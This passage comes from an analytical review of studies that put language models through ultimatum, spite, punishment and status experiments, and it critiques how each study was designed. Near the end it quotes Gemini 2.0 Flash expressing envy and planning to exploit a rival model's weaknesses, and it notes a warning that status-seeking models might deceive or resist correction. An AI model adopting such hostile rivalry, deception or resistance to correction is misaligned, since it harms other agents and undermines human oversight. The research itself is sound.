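| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
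| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |

For comparison, Nunnari and Pozzi's average human alpha of 0.467 corresponds to a minimum acceptable offer of 24 per cent. Four of the models would accept less than that and two would require more. The implied alphas are only conversions of the averages, though, and alpha rises very steeply as the minimum approaches one half. A minimum of 45 per cent gives an alpha of 4.5, a minimum of 49 per cent gives 24.5, and no finite alpha gives a minimum of 50 per cent. Mistral's alpha of 7.1 is therefore better read as a sign that it insists, inconsistently, on an equal split than as a sign of extreme envy.

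A person who expects others to be like herself would offer about as little as she would accept, but the models' offers do not match their own acceptance thresholds in this way. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the selfish benchmark as both proposer and responder. Llama 3.3 would accept 10% of the money but offered more than 40%.

Averages over all the prompts also hide most of what happened. The next table gives the mean offer for each pairing of players, calculated from Araujo and Uhlig's regressions and averaged over the four sums. (It omits Llama 3.2, which gave usable answers too unevenly for such an average. At $10, its fitted offers ranged from 68 to 100 per cent.)

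| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising, against an AI | Advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 30 | 50 | 10 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 73 | 3 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 67 | 62 | 62 |

When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered almost everything, but it advised a person in the same position to offer almost nothing. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek's model also recommended smaller offers than they made when playing for themselves, though for DeepSeek's model the difference was small when the opponent was human. When playing for themselves, Mistral, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek's model offered more to humans than to AIs, while Gemma and Llama 3.3 offered less.

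The size of the sum affected the models' offers more than it affects people's. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points in four models, raised Gemma's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. Offers changed even more within individual pairings. According to the regressions, DeepSeek's model offered another AI 54 per cent of $10 but 6 per cent of $10,000. Gemma advised people facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10, but about 86 per cent of $10,000.

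The responders' minimums also changed with the stakes. DeepSeek's model and Gemma lowered theirs by about 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the stakes. People's minimums also fall as stakes rise. Llama 3.3's minimum rose when it played on its own behalf against another AI, from about 2 per cent of $10 to about half of $10,000. Llama 3.2 required at least half in every pairing except that one, where it accepted far less.

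Araujo and Uhlig emphasise that the offers are predictable from the sum and the players. Their regressions explain between 84 and 94 per cent of the variation in offers for four of the six models, but only 29 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 14 per cent for Mistral. Even predictable offers need not come from a stable preference about payoffs. No fixed alpha and beta can produce offers that depend this much on the size of the sum or on whose money the model is dividing.

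### Offers above one half

People rarely offer more than half, and inequity aversion cannot explain such offers. Once a proposer has offered half, each further dollar she gives away leaves her a dollar poorer and puts her two dollars further behind the responder. In the linear model, she would do this willingly only if alpha were below −0.5, that is, if she valued the responder's money more than her own even while she had less. Araujo and Uhlig call such offers the "altruistic mode".

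In their January 2026 text, Araujo and Uhlig attribute this mode mainly to post-training. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that raters prefer, may over-correct for politeness. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, gives the same explanation. It remains a conjecture because Araujo and Uhlig did not compare any model before and after this training.

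In the abstract of the earlier National Bureau of Economic Research version, Araujo and Uhlig's third main result was that models give up a large share of the money they could have earned. The later abstract replaces this with the finding that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". On this account, a model would offer 90 per cent to reduce the risk of refusal, not to enrich its opponent.

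The January text already contained evidence for that reading. Araujo and Uhlig went through the models' stated reasons and found that most of the generous ones treated rejection as the main danger and appealed to fairness to secure acceptance. Mistral, advising a person playing against an AI, recommended keeping $1 and handing over $9 to make a non-zero result more likely. Some answers called the game zero-sum, or appealed to tit-for-tat although there was only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason does not reliably show how a model arrived at its number.

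The models' own minimums help test whether fear of refusal explains their offers. Mistral, playing for itself, offered another AI 52 per cent on average and, as responder, set a minimum of about 48 per cent for offers from an AI. A cautious proposer could well make that offer if it expected its opponent to behave as it would itself. Llama 3.3 offered another AI 94 per cent, but its own minimum as responder was only 28 per cent. On the same assumption, fear of refusal would justify an offer of only about a third.

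Llama 3.3's advice is even harder to explain by fear of rejection. The opponent can refuse a low offer just as easily when the money belongs to the user, yet the model recommended offering 3 per cent. Perhaps the model places some value on a user's money and almost none on its own, so it treats only acceptance as success when it plays for itself. That would also fit the politeness account, since a helpful assistant should protect the person it is working for, but it would not explain why Mistral and Llama 3.2 told users to give most of their money away.

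Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator gifts is a more direct test. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was one of five models that offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without being refused. Its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. Caution explains why these offers exceeded its dictator gifts, which were almost always zero, but not why other models offered less when the other player could refuse.

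### How much money the models left on the table

To measure how much proposers lost through these choices, Araujo and Uhlig compared each proposer's payoff with the most it could have earned. That maximum depends on the smallest offer the responder would accept. They assumed this was 25 per cent for a human responder, and for an AI they used the average minimum that the same model had given in that situation. They counted the proposer's payoff as zero if the offer fell below this minimum.

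When Llama 3.3 played for itself against an AI, it lost 96 per cent of the attainable payoff by giving it away. GPT-5 mini lost 8 per cent against an AI and 60 per cent against a person by offering too little. Its offers to people averaged 18 per cent, so most people would have refused under the 25 per cent assumption.

When GPT-5 mini advised a person against an AI, its calculated loss was also 96 per cent. Its offers and the assumed minimum were both around 1 per cent of the money, and most offers must have fallen just short. An offer that is too low by a fraction of a percentage point therefore counts as heavily as giving everything away. BFI's summary, that models "leave money on the table" by offering more than necessary, is true of Llama 3.3 but not of GPT-5 mini.

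*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47 per cent on average, close to the human range, and none showed the extremes of the earlier models. The minimum offers they would accept fell as the stakes rose, as people's do. Offers rose by 4 to 25 percentage points when the responder was human, and minimums rose by 11 to 26 points when the model acted for a human.

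Gu proposes that repeated rounds of post-training have led these models to behave as if they were human. A simpler possibility is that the models learned that human responders are demanding, because a great deal of text describes people rejecting low offers. That would explain why they make larger offers to people and recommend higher minimums for them, without any change in how the models represent themselves.

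### Fitted envy and guilt

Several studies have turned ultimatum choices into values of alpha and beta. Ross and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-4 and its contemporaries concluded that most models had less envy than people and more guilt. (Llama 2 13B was an exception. It refused every offer, which made its alpha too large to plot.)

The guilt result depends on a formula that does not suit the game. Ross and colleagues set beta equal to one minus the average share a model offered. GPT-4 offered 46 per cent and gets a beta of 0.54, while GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62 per cent and gets only 0.38. A model that offered nothing would get a beta of 1, the highest score for guilt, and the selfish proposer who offered a third in the example above would get 0.67.

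Ross and colleagues took the formula from a human study by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, where it fits the task. Dictators in that study chose between keeping the whole sum P, which left the other player nothing, and giving both players the same amount x. Keeping everything is worth P − βP, so a dictator who is indifferent between the two options has β = 1 − x/P. If the x at which the dictator is indifferent is low, the dictator would sacrifice a lot for equality. A low ultimatum offer means nearly the reverse, so putting the offer in place of x gives less generous proposers a higher β.

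Even with a corrected formula, one could not recover beta from the offers alone. In the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a proposer who knows how responders behave does best by offering a third if their beta is below about 0.24. This includes every negative value, so someone who enjoys being ahead makes the same offer as someone who feels slightly guilty about it. The best offer is 44 per cent for a beta between 0.24 and 0.5, and half for a beta above 0.5. An offer of half is still weak evidence of a high beta unless one knows what the proposer expects, because a selfish proposer who believes responders will refuse anything less will also offer half.

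*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, the 2025 study of a Gemma model, has the same problem. It does not state a formula for beta, but it appears to use the one from Ross and colleagues, one minus the offer. That formula gives the reported beta of 0.542 for an average offer of 45.8 per cent, which is close to the 46 to 48 per cent that the model offered in the runs that assigned the players a gender.

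Gemma's alpha of 0.454 is inconsistent with its reported acceptance of any positive offer. An agent with that alpha would refuse any share below 0.454/1.908, or 23.8 per cent. It would turn down $1 from any sum of $5 or more, and $2 from a sum of $9 or $10. Accepting $1 out of $10 leaves a responder $8 behind the proposer and is worth 1 − 8α, so a responder who accepts must have an alpha of 0.125 or less.

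The whole-dollar offers may explain these figures. The sums ran from $2 to $10, and the smallest positive offer was $1. Treating $1 as the model's threshold gives an alpha of 0.125 for a sum of $10, 0.5 for $4 and 1 for $3. A responder with no envy could produce these figures because it was never offered 50 cents. Averaging over small sums would then make a model that accepts everything look moderately envious. The same rounding affects Ross and colleagues' alphas, but it can only raise them, which strengthens their finding of low envy.

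The Gemma study emphasizes that its beta came out larger than its alpha, which it describes as a reversal of the typical human pattern. Its beta estimate cannot support that claim, and the human pattern is less settled than the description implies. Nunnari and Pozzi's weighted averages put alpha (0.467) above beta (0.331), but alpha is larger in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates in their data. When they correct for possible publication bias, the average alpha (0.340) falls below the average beta (0.400).

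## Paying to make another player worse off

Rejecting a low ultimatum offer harms the proposer, but envy or retaliation can explain the rejection as well as spite can. To test for spite, an experimenter has to give the agent a chance to harm another player and remove the other motives for doing so. The table shows which motives could still lead an agent to pay for harm in each of three situations.

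| Motive | The agent is already ahead | The target did nothing wrong | Nobody will learn who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative-standing preference | Yes, if the lead grows | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliation | Yes | No | Yes, unless the aim is to deter |
| Norm enforcement | Yes | No | Yes, unless the aim is to deter |
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only spite and a preference for relative standing pass all three tests. An agent's choices can distinguish the two when the harm leaves its lead unchanged, for example when it pays one point to destroy one of the other player's points. Only a spiteful agent would do that, and only if w, the weight it puts on the other player's loss, is above 1.

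Secrecy can also increase harm. A spiteful agent may hold back when others can see its actions, to avoid retaliation, whereas an agent that punishes to deter others has less reason to act in secret.

### How often people destroy each other's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put people in anonymous groups of four, where they first won money by betting. Two of the four, chosen by alphabetical order, received larger stakes and an extra gift, which left them with about £11 each while the other two had about £6. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to "eliminate" other people's winnings. Nobody could gain money by doing so, but 62.5 per cent of subjects destroyed some winnings, and the average subject lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings.

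Envy explains part of this, but the effect of the price does not fit the Fehr-Schmidt model. Under the four values of alpha that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 per cent of subjects who are behind two or three others should burn money when destroying a pound costs 10 pence, but only 10 per cent should when it costs 25 pence. Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price and the decision to burn, and the amounts burned began to fall noticeably only at 25 pence.

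The design also gave subjects grievances. Disadvantaged subjects cared whether the others had won their money or received it as a gift. Advantaged subjects seemed to expect others to burn their money, and to retaliate in advance. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive to retaliate by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen subject, so a subject whose burning took effect lost nothing to anyone else's. Almost half of the subjects still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings, and about three in four seemed to base their decisions on the others' rank.

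The joy-of-destruction game removes more of the ordinary reasons for harming someone. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008), two players each received an endowment and simultaneously decided how much of the other's to destroy, over repeated rounds. In one treatment, money also disappeared at random, so a player could pass off destruction as bad luck, and players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. When destruction was visible, it quickly died out. The abstract, as quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), attributes this to fear of retaliation.

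Random losses may also ease players' consciences, besides hiding who did the damage. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) describes a one-shot version in which two players start with equal amounts and can pay to reduce each other's. They did so significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. There was no later round in which to take revenge, so conscience probably explains the difference. Some of the 40 per cent may have the same cause. A player who cheaply destroys the other's money from an equal start also moves ahead, so these games don't separate spite from a wish to lead.

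Harm to generous people is a third human baseline. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter studied it in 2008 with a public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reused the design for language models. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. In one condition, players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. Teo reports that this option raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. But some players punished those who had contributed most. Economists call this antisocial punishment, and its frequency varied between societies.

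Everybody receives the same amount from the pot, so the highest contributor earns the least before any punishment, and envy cannot explain why anyone would punish her. Retaliation can explain it, since free riders who have lost tokens may punish the contributors they suspect of punishing them. The clearest evidence of spite would come from the first round, when there is no earlier punishment to retaliate against.

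### Eight models divide points with a peer

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, used an allocation game and questionnaires to look for envy in eight language models. In the game, a model chooses one of four options, each of which gives points to it and to a peer model. It is then told that it is ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and may change its answer. Next it is told what the peer supposedly chose, and may change its answer again. The game used three payoff tables. The entries below give the model's points, then the peer's, with the model's lead in brackets.

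| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues mislabel two of the tables. They write that relative standing does not change in the constant-gap table, but option A puts the model behind and the other three put it ahead. They also describe the decreasing-gap table as a trade-off between earning points and keeping a lead. But among the options that give a lead, B earns the most points and no other option gives a larger lead, so the model does not have to choose between the two.

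In the constant-gap table, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is 5 − 2α for option A and 4 − 2β for option B, so a model prefers B if α − β is above 0.5. An inequity-averse model with an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.2 would choose B, and so would a competitive one with an α of 0 and a β of −0.6. A person with Nunnari and Pozzi's average α and β would choose A. Choosing B suggests a fairly strong dislike of being behind or a liking for being ahead, but it doesn't show which.

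Option C is more informative. Moving from B to C takes three points from both the model and the peer, so the lead stays at 2. A model that puts any value on its own points and otherwise cares only about the gap would never make that move. A spiteful model would if 1 + w > 4 − 2w, or w > 1. The same holds for moving from B to C in the decreasing-gap table. In the increasing-gap table, moving to C adds one point to the lead but loses the model two of its own points, so a very competitive model, with a beta below −2, would choose C without any spite.

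Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn in the constant-gap table. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suspect that the models' ethical explanations hide a competitive motive, since B gives the largest available lead. But both models also stayed with B in the increasing-gap table, where C and D would have given them larger leads, so any preference they have for leading is limited. B is also the only option in which both players gain and the model comes out ahead, which is roughly the reason Claude gave.

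The scoring makes these choices harder to interpret. The "self-first" score is meant to measure how far a model puts its own points first, but its formula makes it rise as the model gives up points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also report that Claude's and DeepSeek's scores for attention to the lead fell in the increasing-gap table, which they take as a sign of less concern with relative gains. But by their formula, choosing B scores 1.0 in the constant-gap table and 0.8 in the increasing-gap table, so the score falls even if a model chooses B in both.

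Qwen-3-30B first chose A, then switched to C after learning of an aggressive move by its peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite-driven, because the model gave up four points to lower the peer's score. It could have gained the same lead by choosing B and giving up only one point, so a wish to lead does not explain the choice. Spite with w above 1 would explain it, but so would retaliation for the peer's move.

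A third possibility is that the model got the arithmetic wrong. In another transcript, option D would leave DeepSeek with −3 points and its peer with −4. DeepSeek defended this option by describing the one-point difference as "in their favor", though it was in DeepSeek's own favour. It also wrote that matching the peer's choice would signal that it could not be exploited, which is a motive of deterrence rather than spite. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that C and D gave it the same lead as B but fewer points, and chose B.

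Llama 4 Maverick is the best candidate for spite in the study. In the constant-gap table, it had high scores both for giving up its own points and for reducing the peer's, so it chose C or D at least some of the time. In the increasing-gap table, it also chose options that hurt both players, though an extreme preference for being ahead would be enough to explain those choices.

High scores can also come from erratic choices. A model that picked at random in the constant-gap table would average 0.41 for giving up its own points and 0.52 for reducing the peer's, while a model that always chose B would score 0.125 and 0.42. Llama's lead score was only moderately high, and every option except A earns the maximum lead score, so Llama must have sometimes chosen A, the option kindest to the peer, as well as options that harm both players. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say the model escalated when it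 was behind, but we would need a count of its choices after each cue to tell whether this was a reaction or noise.

The prompt also encouraged competition. It presented the game as a 100-point evaluation before the first choice, and later turns showed whether the model was winning. Claude justified its small lead as reasonable in a "competitive evaluation". A model whose only goal is to beat the peer is indifferent between B, C and D in the constant-gap table, so it might choose C by chance, with no ill will towards the peer.

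The "lagging significantly" cue could help with this problem, because it put a model too far behind for any available option to close the gap. Harming the other player at its own expense could not then help the model win, so choosing C over B after that cue would be better evidence of spite. The main scores average over all the cues, so they don't show how models chose after this one.

### Punishing unfair allocations

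In a third-party punishment game, an observer sees one player divide money with another and can pay to punish the divider. The division does not affect the observer, who therefore has no personal grievance. Liu, Dai and colleagues (*Outraged AI*, 2025) ran this game with 1,159 adults and 4,068 model agents, made by giving each of four models the profiles of 1,017 human participants. The divider split 30 points, keeping between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

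The models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15 to 15 to 16 to 14, then stayed high, and the price generally affected it less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

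That jump is strong evidence against spite. A spiteful observer with w = 0.4 would pay up to 6 points to destroy a divider's 15, and up to 6.4 points to destroy 16, so its behaviour should hardly change between the two splits. Envy does not predict a jump either, because the observer is already 5 points behind the divider at the equal split and only 6 behind at the next one. A rule that unequal splits deserve punishment fits the results much better.

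Liu and colleagues conclude that the models put emotion ahead of cost. In the main study, each agent had to rate its feelings before deciding, and in a separate comparison, asking for these ratings increased punishment. The profiles also included a score for sensitivity to injustice. Both features of the prompt encourage outrage, so the punishment rates are weaker evidence of what a model would do without them.

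Not all models punish so readily. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave much the same task to five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits almost regardless of the price, Qwen 2.5 rarely punished at all, and the GPT models punished at average rates close to the human rate.

Li and Shirado also wrote a version in which the model itself is the victim. It has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can spend 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. A model that spends the points may be spiteful, or it may be retaliating against the partner for refusing to cooperate. The design cannot distinguish these motives without a matching case in which the partner cooperated.

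### Punishment in groups of models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) tested whether punishment supports cooperation among language models as it does among people. Four agents played a ten-round public goods game in which each point spent on punishment removed three from the target. The median model used punishment in 97 per cent of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round, enough to remove 7.5 points.

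Four of the nine models that could be compared cooperated less, as measured by their final-round contributions. In one model, contributions fell by 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

Judging whether agents are spiteful requires knowing whom they punish. Heavy spending on punishment is not evidence of spite, because agents could spend the same amount on punishing free riders, on revenge or on hurting other players at random. The link between punishment and falling contributions is also inconclusive. Punishing generous agents would discourage generosity, but agents that have lost points to punishment might also keep more for themselves, whatever the punishers intended.

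Teo measured this in six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The prompt told each agent that its targets would not know who had punished them. Teo then estimated how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it had contributed. A positive slope means that more generous agents were punished more.

| Parameters | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
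|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished generous agents most heavily in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate against. In later rounds, the punishment an agent received barely correlated with the punishment it gave out next, which is also evidence against retaliation. These agents secretly paid to harm the poorest and most generous members of their group. This is the closest that any result with language models comes to the pattern expected from spite.

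The evidence is still weak. The largest model did the opposite and punished low contributors, and the 7 billion parameter model reversed direction after the first round. Teo warns that the slopes also changed substantially when the prompt called the same sanction a deduction or a fee, and treats the finding as needing replication.

The model might also have misunderstood the task. The prompt lists how many tokens each member contributed, and the model has to give each member a number from 0 to 10. A small model might write larger numbers beside larger contributions, or treat punishment points as a reward. Asking the model how its answer would change each member's earnings, as Ross and colleagues did before their ultimatum games, would expose such mistakes.

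### The missing experiment

No published money-burning or joy-of-destruction experiment appears to have let language models decide whether to destroy the money. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested people instead, and its result concerns what they think others deserve. Participants could spend their own money to reduce the pay of others who had done a counting task, and on average they destroyed 36 per cent of the earnings of those who had relied on a language model throughout.

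In the closest test that researchers have given models, which comes from Charness and Rabin, a player chooses between an option that gives them 200 and the other player 800, and one that gives both nothing. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) included it among several allocation games. When the prompt told models to be averse to inequality, most chose the more equal option in these games, but DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B kept the 200/800 split in this one. The player choosing would get less than the other under that split, so choosing nothing for both is a sign of envy. When the prompt assigns the preference, though, the results can show only how well a model plays the role it was given.

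A simple, direct test would give a model 12 points and an anonymous player, who has made no decision, 8. In one version, the model can pay 1 point to destroy 4 of the other player's. A self-interested or inequity-averse model declines, while a spiteful model accepts if w is above 0.25 and a competitive one accepts if its beta is below −1/3. In a second version, the same payment destroys only 1 point and leaves the lead at 4, so only a model with w above 1 should accept. A control in which the payment destroys nothing would identify models that spend points by mistake or because the prompt offers the option. The experimenter could run all three versions with and without a line saying that the other player will learn who was responsible.

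## Rank and status as goals

Status-seekers value rank, which is a coarser measure than the payoff gap. A runner who wins by a second ranks as high as one who wins by a minute. Someone who cares only about rank would therefore give something up to move from just behind a rival to just ahead, but not to extend the lead.

With two players, a larger lead never means a lower rank, so no single choice can set the two motives against each other. Three players are enough. Suppose an agent can choose between these two allocations:

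| Option | Agent | Second player | Third player | Agent's rank | Agent's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 11 | Last | −1 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 14 | Second | −2 |

Option B gives the agent 1 less than option A and moves it up a place, but leaves it further behind the others on average. An agent that values a place at more than 1 chooses B. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, A is worth 10 − α and B is worth 9 − 2.5α − 0.5β, so an agent would choose B only if its β were below −2 − 3α. A competitive agent with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5 chooses A. A spiteful agent also chooses A, because the other two players receive a total of 22 either way.

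Two other kinds of behaviour can look like status-seeking. People often want rank for the benefits it brings, such as a promotion, and they should lose interest once those benefits stop. People also defer to those who rank above them, which shows only that they recognise the rank. A junior doctor who accepts a consultant's diagnosis may not want to become a consultant.

### What people give up for rank

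In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About 48 per cent chose the first, accepting half the income to earn more than others. Respondents cared least about their relative position when the choice concerned holiday time.

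Envy could explain many of these answers. In thousands of dollars, the first society is worth 50 − 25β in the Fehr-Schmidt model and the second is worth 100 − 100α, so a person picks the first if α is above 0.5 + β/4. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 40 per cent of people have an α of 1 or 4, and all of them would pick the first society, even those who dislike being ahead. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody gave up any money.

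In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had groups of four play a two-stage game for real money. (The figures here come from the 1999 working paper that preceded their 2004 article.) Each player started with 30 cards and sent some to the experimenter, who mixed everyone's cards and drew one to pick the first-stage winner. The winner's remaining cards then went into a second draw, with enough blanks to make 30, and the winner received $20 if one of their cards came up. Sending more cards raised a player's chance of winning the first stage but lowered their chance of getting the $20 if they did.

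In one version, the experimenters announced the first-stage winner and encouraged the other players to applaud. The 36 players in this version sent 17.7 cards on average, while the 44 players in the version without an announcement sent 16.1. If everyone sends the average number, the extra cards reduce each player's expected earnings from about $2.32 to $2.05.

Both groups also sent more cards than a player who cared only about money would. A player who sends s cards while the other three send S in total wins the $20 with probability s/(s + S) × (30 − s)/30. If all four players maximise their expected winnings, each sends 90/7, or about 13 cards. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning the first stage may carry some status even without applause, though players could also send too many cards because they misjudge the odds. The difference between the two versions is better evidence of status-seeking,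 but it is barely statistically significant and comes entirely from the men, who sent 16.7 cards without applause and 19.7 with it. The women sent 15.3 in both versions.

*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) reports an experiment on rank in which rank could not affect anyone's pay. In France, 585 participants decoded numbers into letters over ten two-minute periods, in groups of three that changed every period. Everyone received a flat wage of 10 units (one euro) per period. Participants could work as much or as little as they liked, and could read magazines instead.

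Without feedback, participants solved an average of 23.2 items per period. When they could see how they ranked in their group, they solved 28.8, and the share of cases in which someone did no work fell from 7.8 to 0.6 per cent. Participants may have worked more because they wanted to rank higher, or because they wanted to do a normal amount of work, which they could judge only once they saw what others did.

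Other participants paid to change the ranking, which is harder to explain by conformity. In one treatment, they could add items to their own score for half a unit of money each. Judging by scores before and after the purchases, they bought about 0.85 items per period on average, and so spent about 4 per cent of their wage. In another, they could remove items from someone else's score at the same price, and they removed about 0.4 items per person per period.

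Concern about payoff gaps can't explain these purchases. Everyone earned the same wage and lost no money when others cut their score, so a participant who paid for rank fell behind in money. Buying items for oneself harmed nobody, which also rules out spite in that treatment. That leaves a wish for rank or for the esteem it brings, which the experiment can't separate because each new group could see how often a participant had come first and last.

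The possibility of sabotage also discouraged work. Participants in that treatment solved only 25.5 items before any sabotage, and did no work in 8.2 per cent of cases. Charness and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to sabotage people from their own school, but more likely to inflate their own scores when competing with them.

None of the language-model experiments discussed here has a comparable test, in which a model must give up something for rank or recognition that earns it nothing. The flat-wage design would be easy to adapt. A model would receive a fixed number of points and could spend some of them on a higher place in a table, which other players could see in one version and only the model could see in another. The existing studies test whether models defer to a partner with higher status, whether they agree with statements about envy, and how they behave when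 told that only one of them can win.

### Deference to assigned status

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 experiment by Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch on Air Force personnel. The Air Force subjects judged whether ambiguous patterns contained more black or more white, and each believed their partner held a different military rank. After seeing the partner's answer, they could change their own. Subjects deferred more to a partner of higher rank, although rank had nothing to do with the task.

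In Barkett's version, two instances of a language model read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. They then learned about each other's status, saw both ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. The table shows how often this happened in about 500 trials per condition.

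| First and second model | Status of first and second | First defers (%) | Second defers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior, junior | 24 | 59 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior, senior | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not stated | 76 | 75 |

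When the two models were identical, the labels alone produced a 35-percentage-point gap. In the mixed pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred about three-quarters of the time regardless of its label. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status labels, and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable.

The figures for equal status don't fit this explanation well. The stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, so the difference in capability did not create a hierarchy. Both models in a mixed pair also deferred far more than two copies of GPT-4.1 nano did. A simpler explanation is that the two copies had fewer chances to defer. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if the two ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. Comparing only the trials in which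 the ratings differed would test this.

The reversed labels may also have failed for a simpler reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older model, might just respond weakly to such labels. Calling GPT-4.1 nano "senior" cut its deference in mixed pairs from 76 to 37 per cent, but calling GPT-3.5 Turbo "senior" barely changed its behaviour. An experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo would test this explanation.

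The wording of the labels also mattered. In a pilot, Barkett described the models' credentials and expertise but did not say who was in charge, and the gap was only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and specified whose judgement took precedence. Barkett therefore interprets the result as obedience to an instruction about how to weigh the two ratings. Deferring to an expert on film reviews may also be sensible, whereas an officer has no special ability to judge black and white patterns.

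Barkett warns that status-seeking models might deceive others or resist correction, but the experiment doesn't test whether models seek status. The prompt assigned each model's status, and nothing the model did could change it. The model that deferred in 59 per cent of trials would have given the same answers whether it wanted a higher position or was indifferent to one.

### What envy questionnaires measure

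Besides the allocation game, Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave eight models four questionnaires adapted from psychology. The first covers benign envy, which makes people try harder, and malicious envy, which makes them resent the person they envy. The second covers how much it hurts when a rival does better in a particular area. The third covers whether situations at work feel like a challenge or a threat. In the fourth, the model compares its character with an imaginary sibling's. The rival or sibling was usually another named model.

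The models reported a lot of envy, with average ratings from 4.7 to 6.7 on the second questionnaire's scale of 1 to 7. GPT-5 mini gave the highest ratings and Claude Haiku some of the lowest. In response to the statement that it found GPT-5 mini's superior intelligence hard to bear, Gemini 2.0 Flash called the "audacity of a lesser model" infuriating and wrote that it planned to look for weaknesses to exploit.

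Agreeing with such a statement has no consequences for a model. The item describes a jealous speaker in the first person, and the prompt asks for a short reflection as well as a rating, which can easily lead a model to write that character's lines. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may "hallucinate emotional states they do not genuinely experience". People can also exaggerate or conceal envy on a questionnaire, but psychologists can check their answers against how they behave elsewhere.

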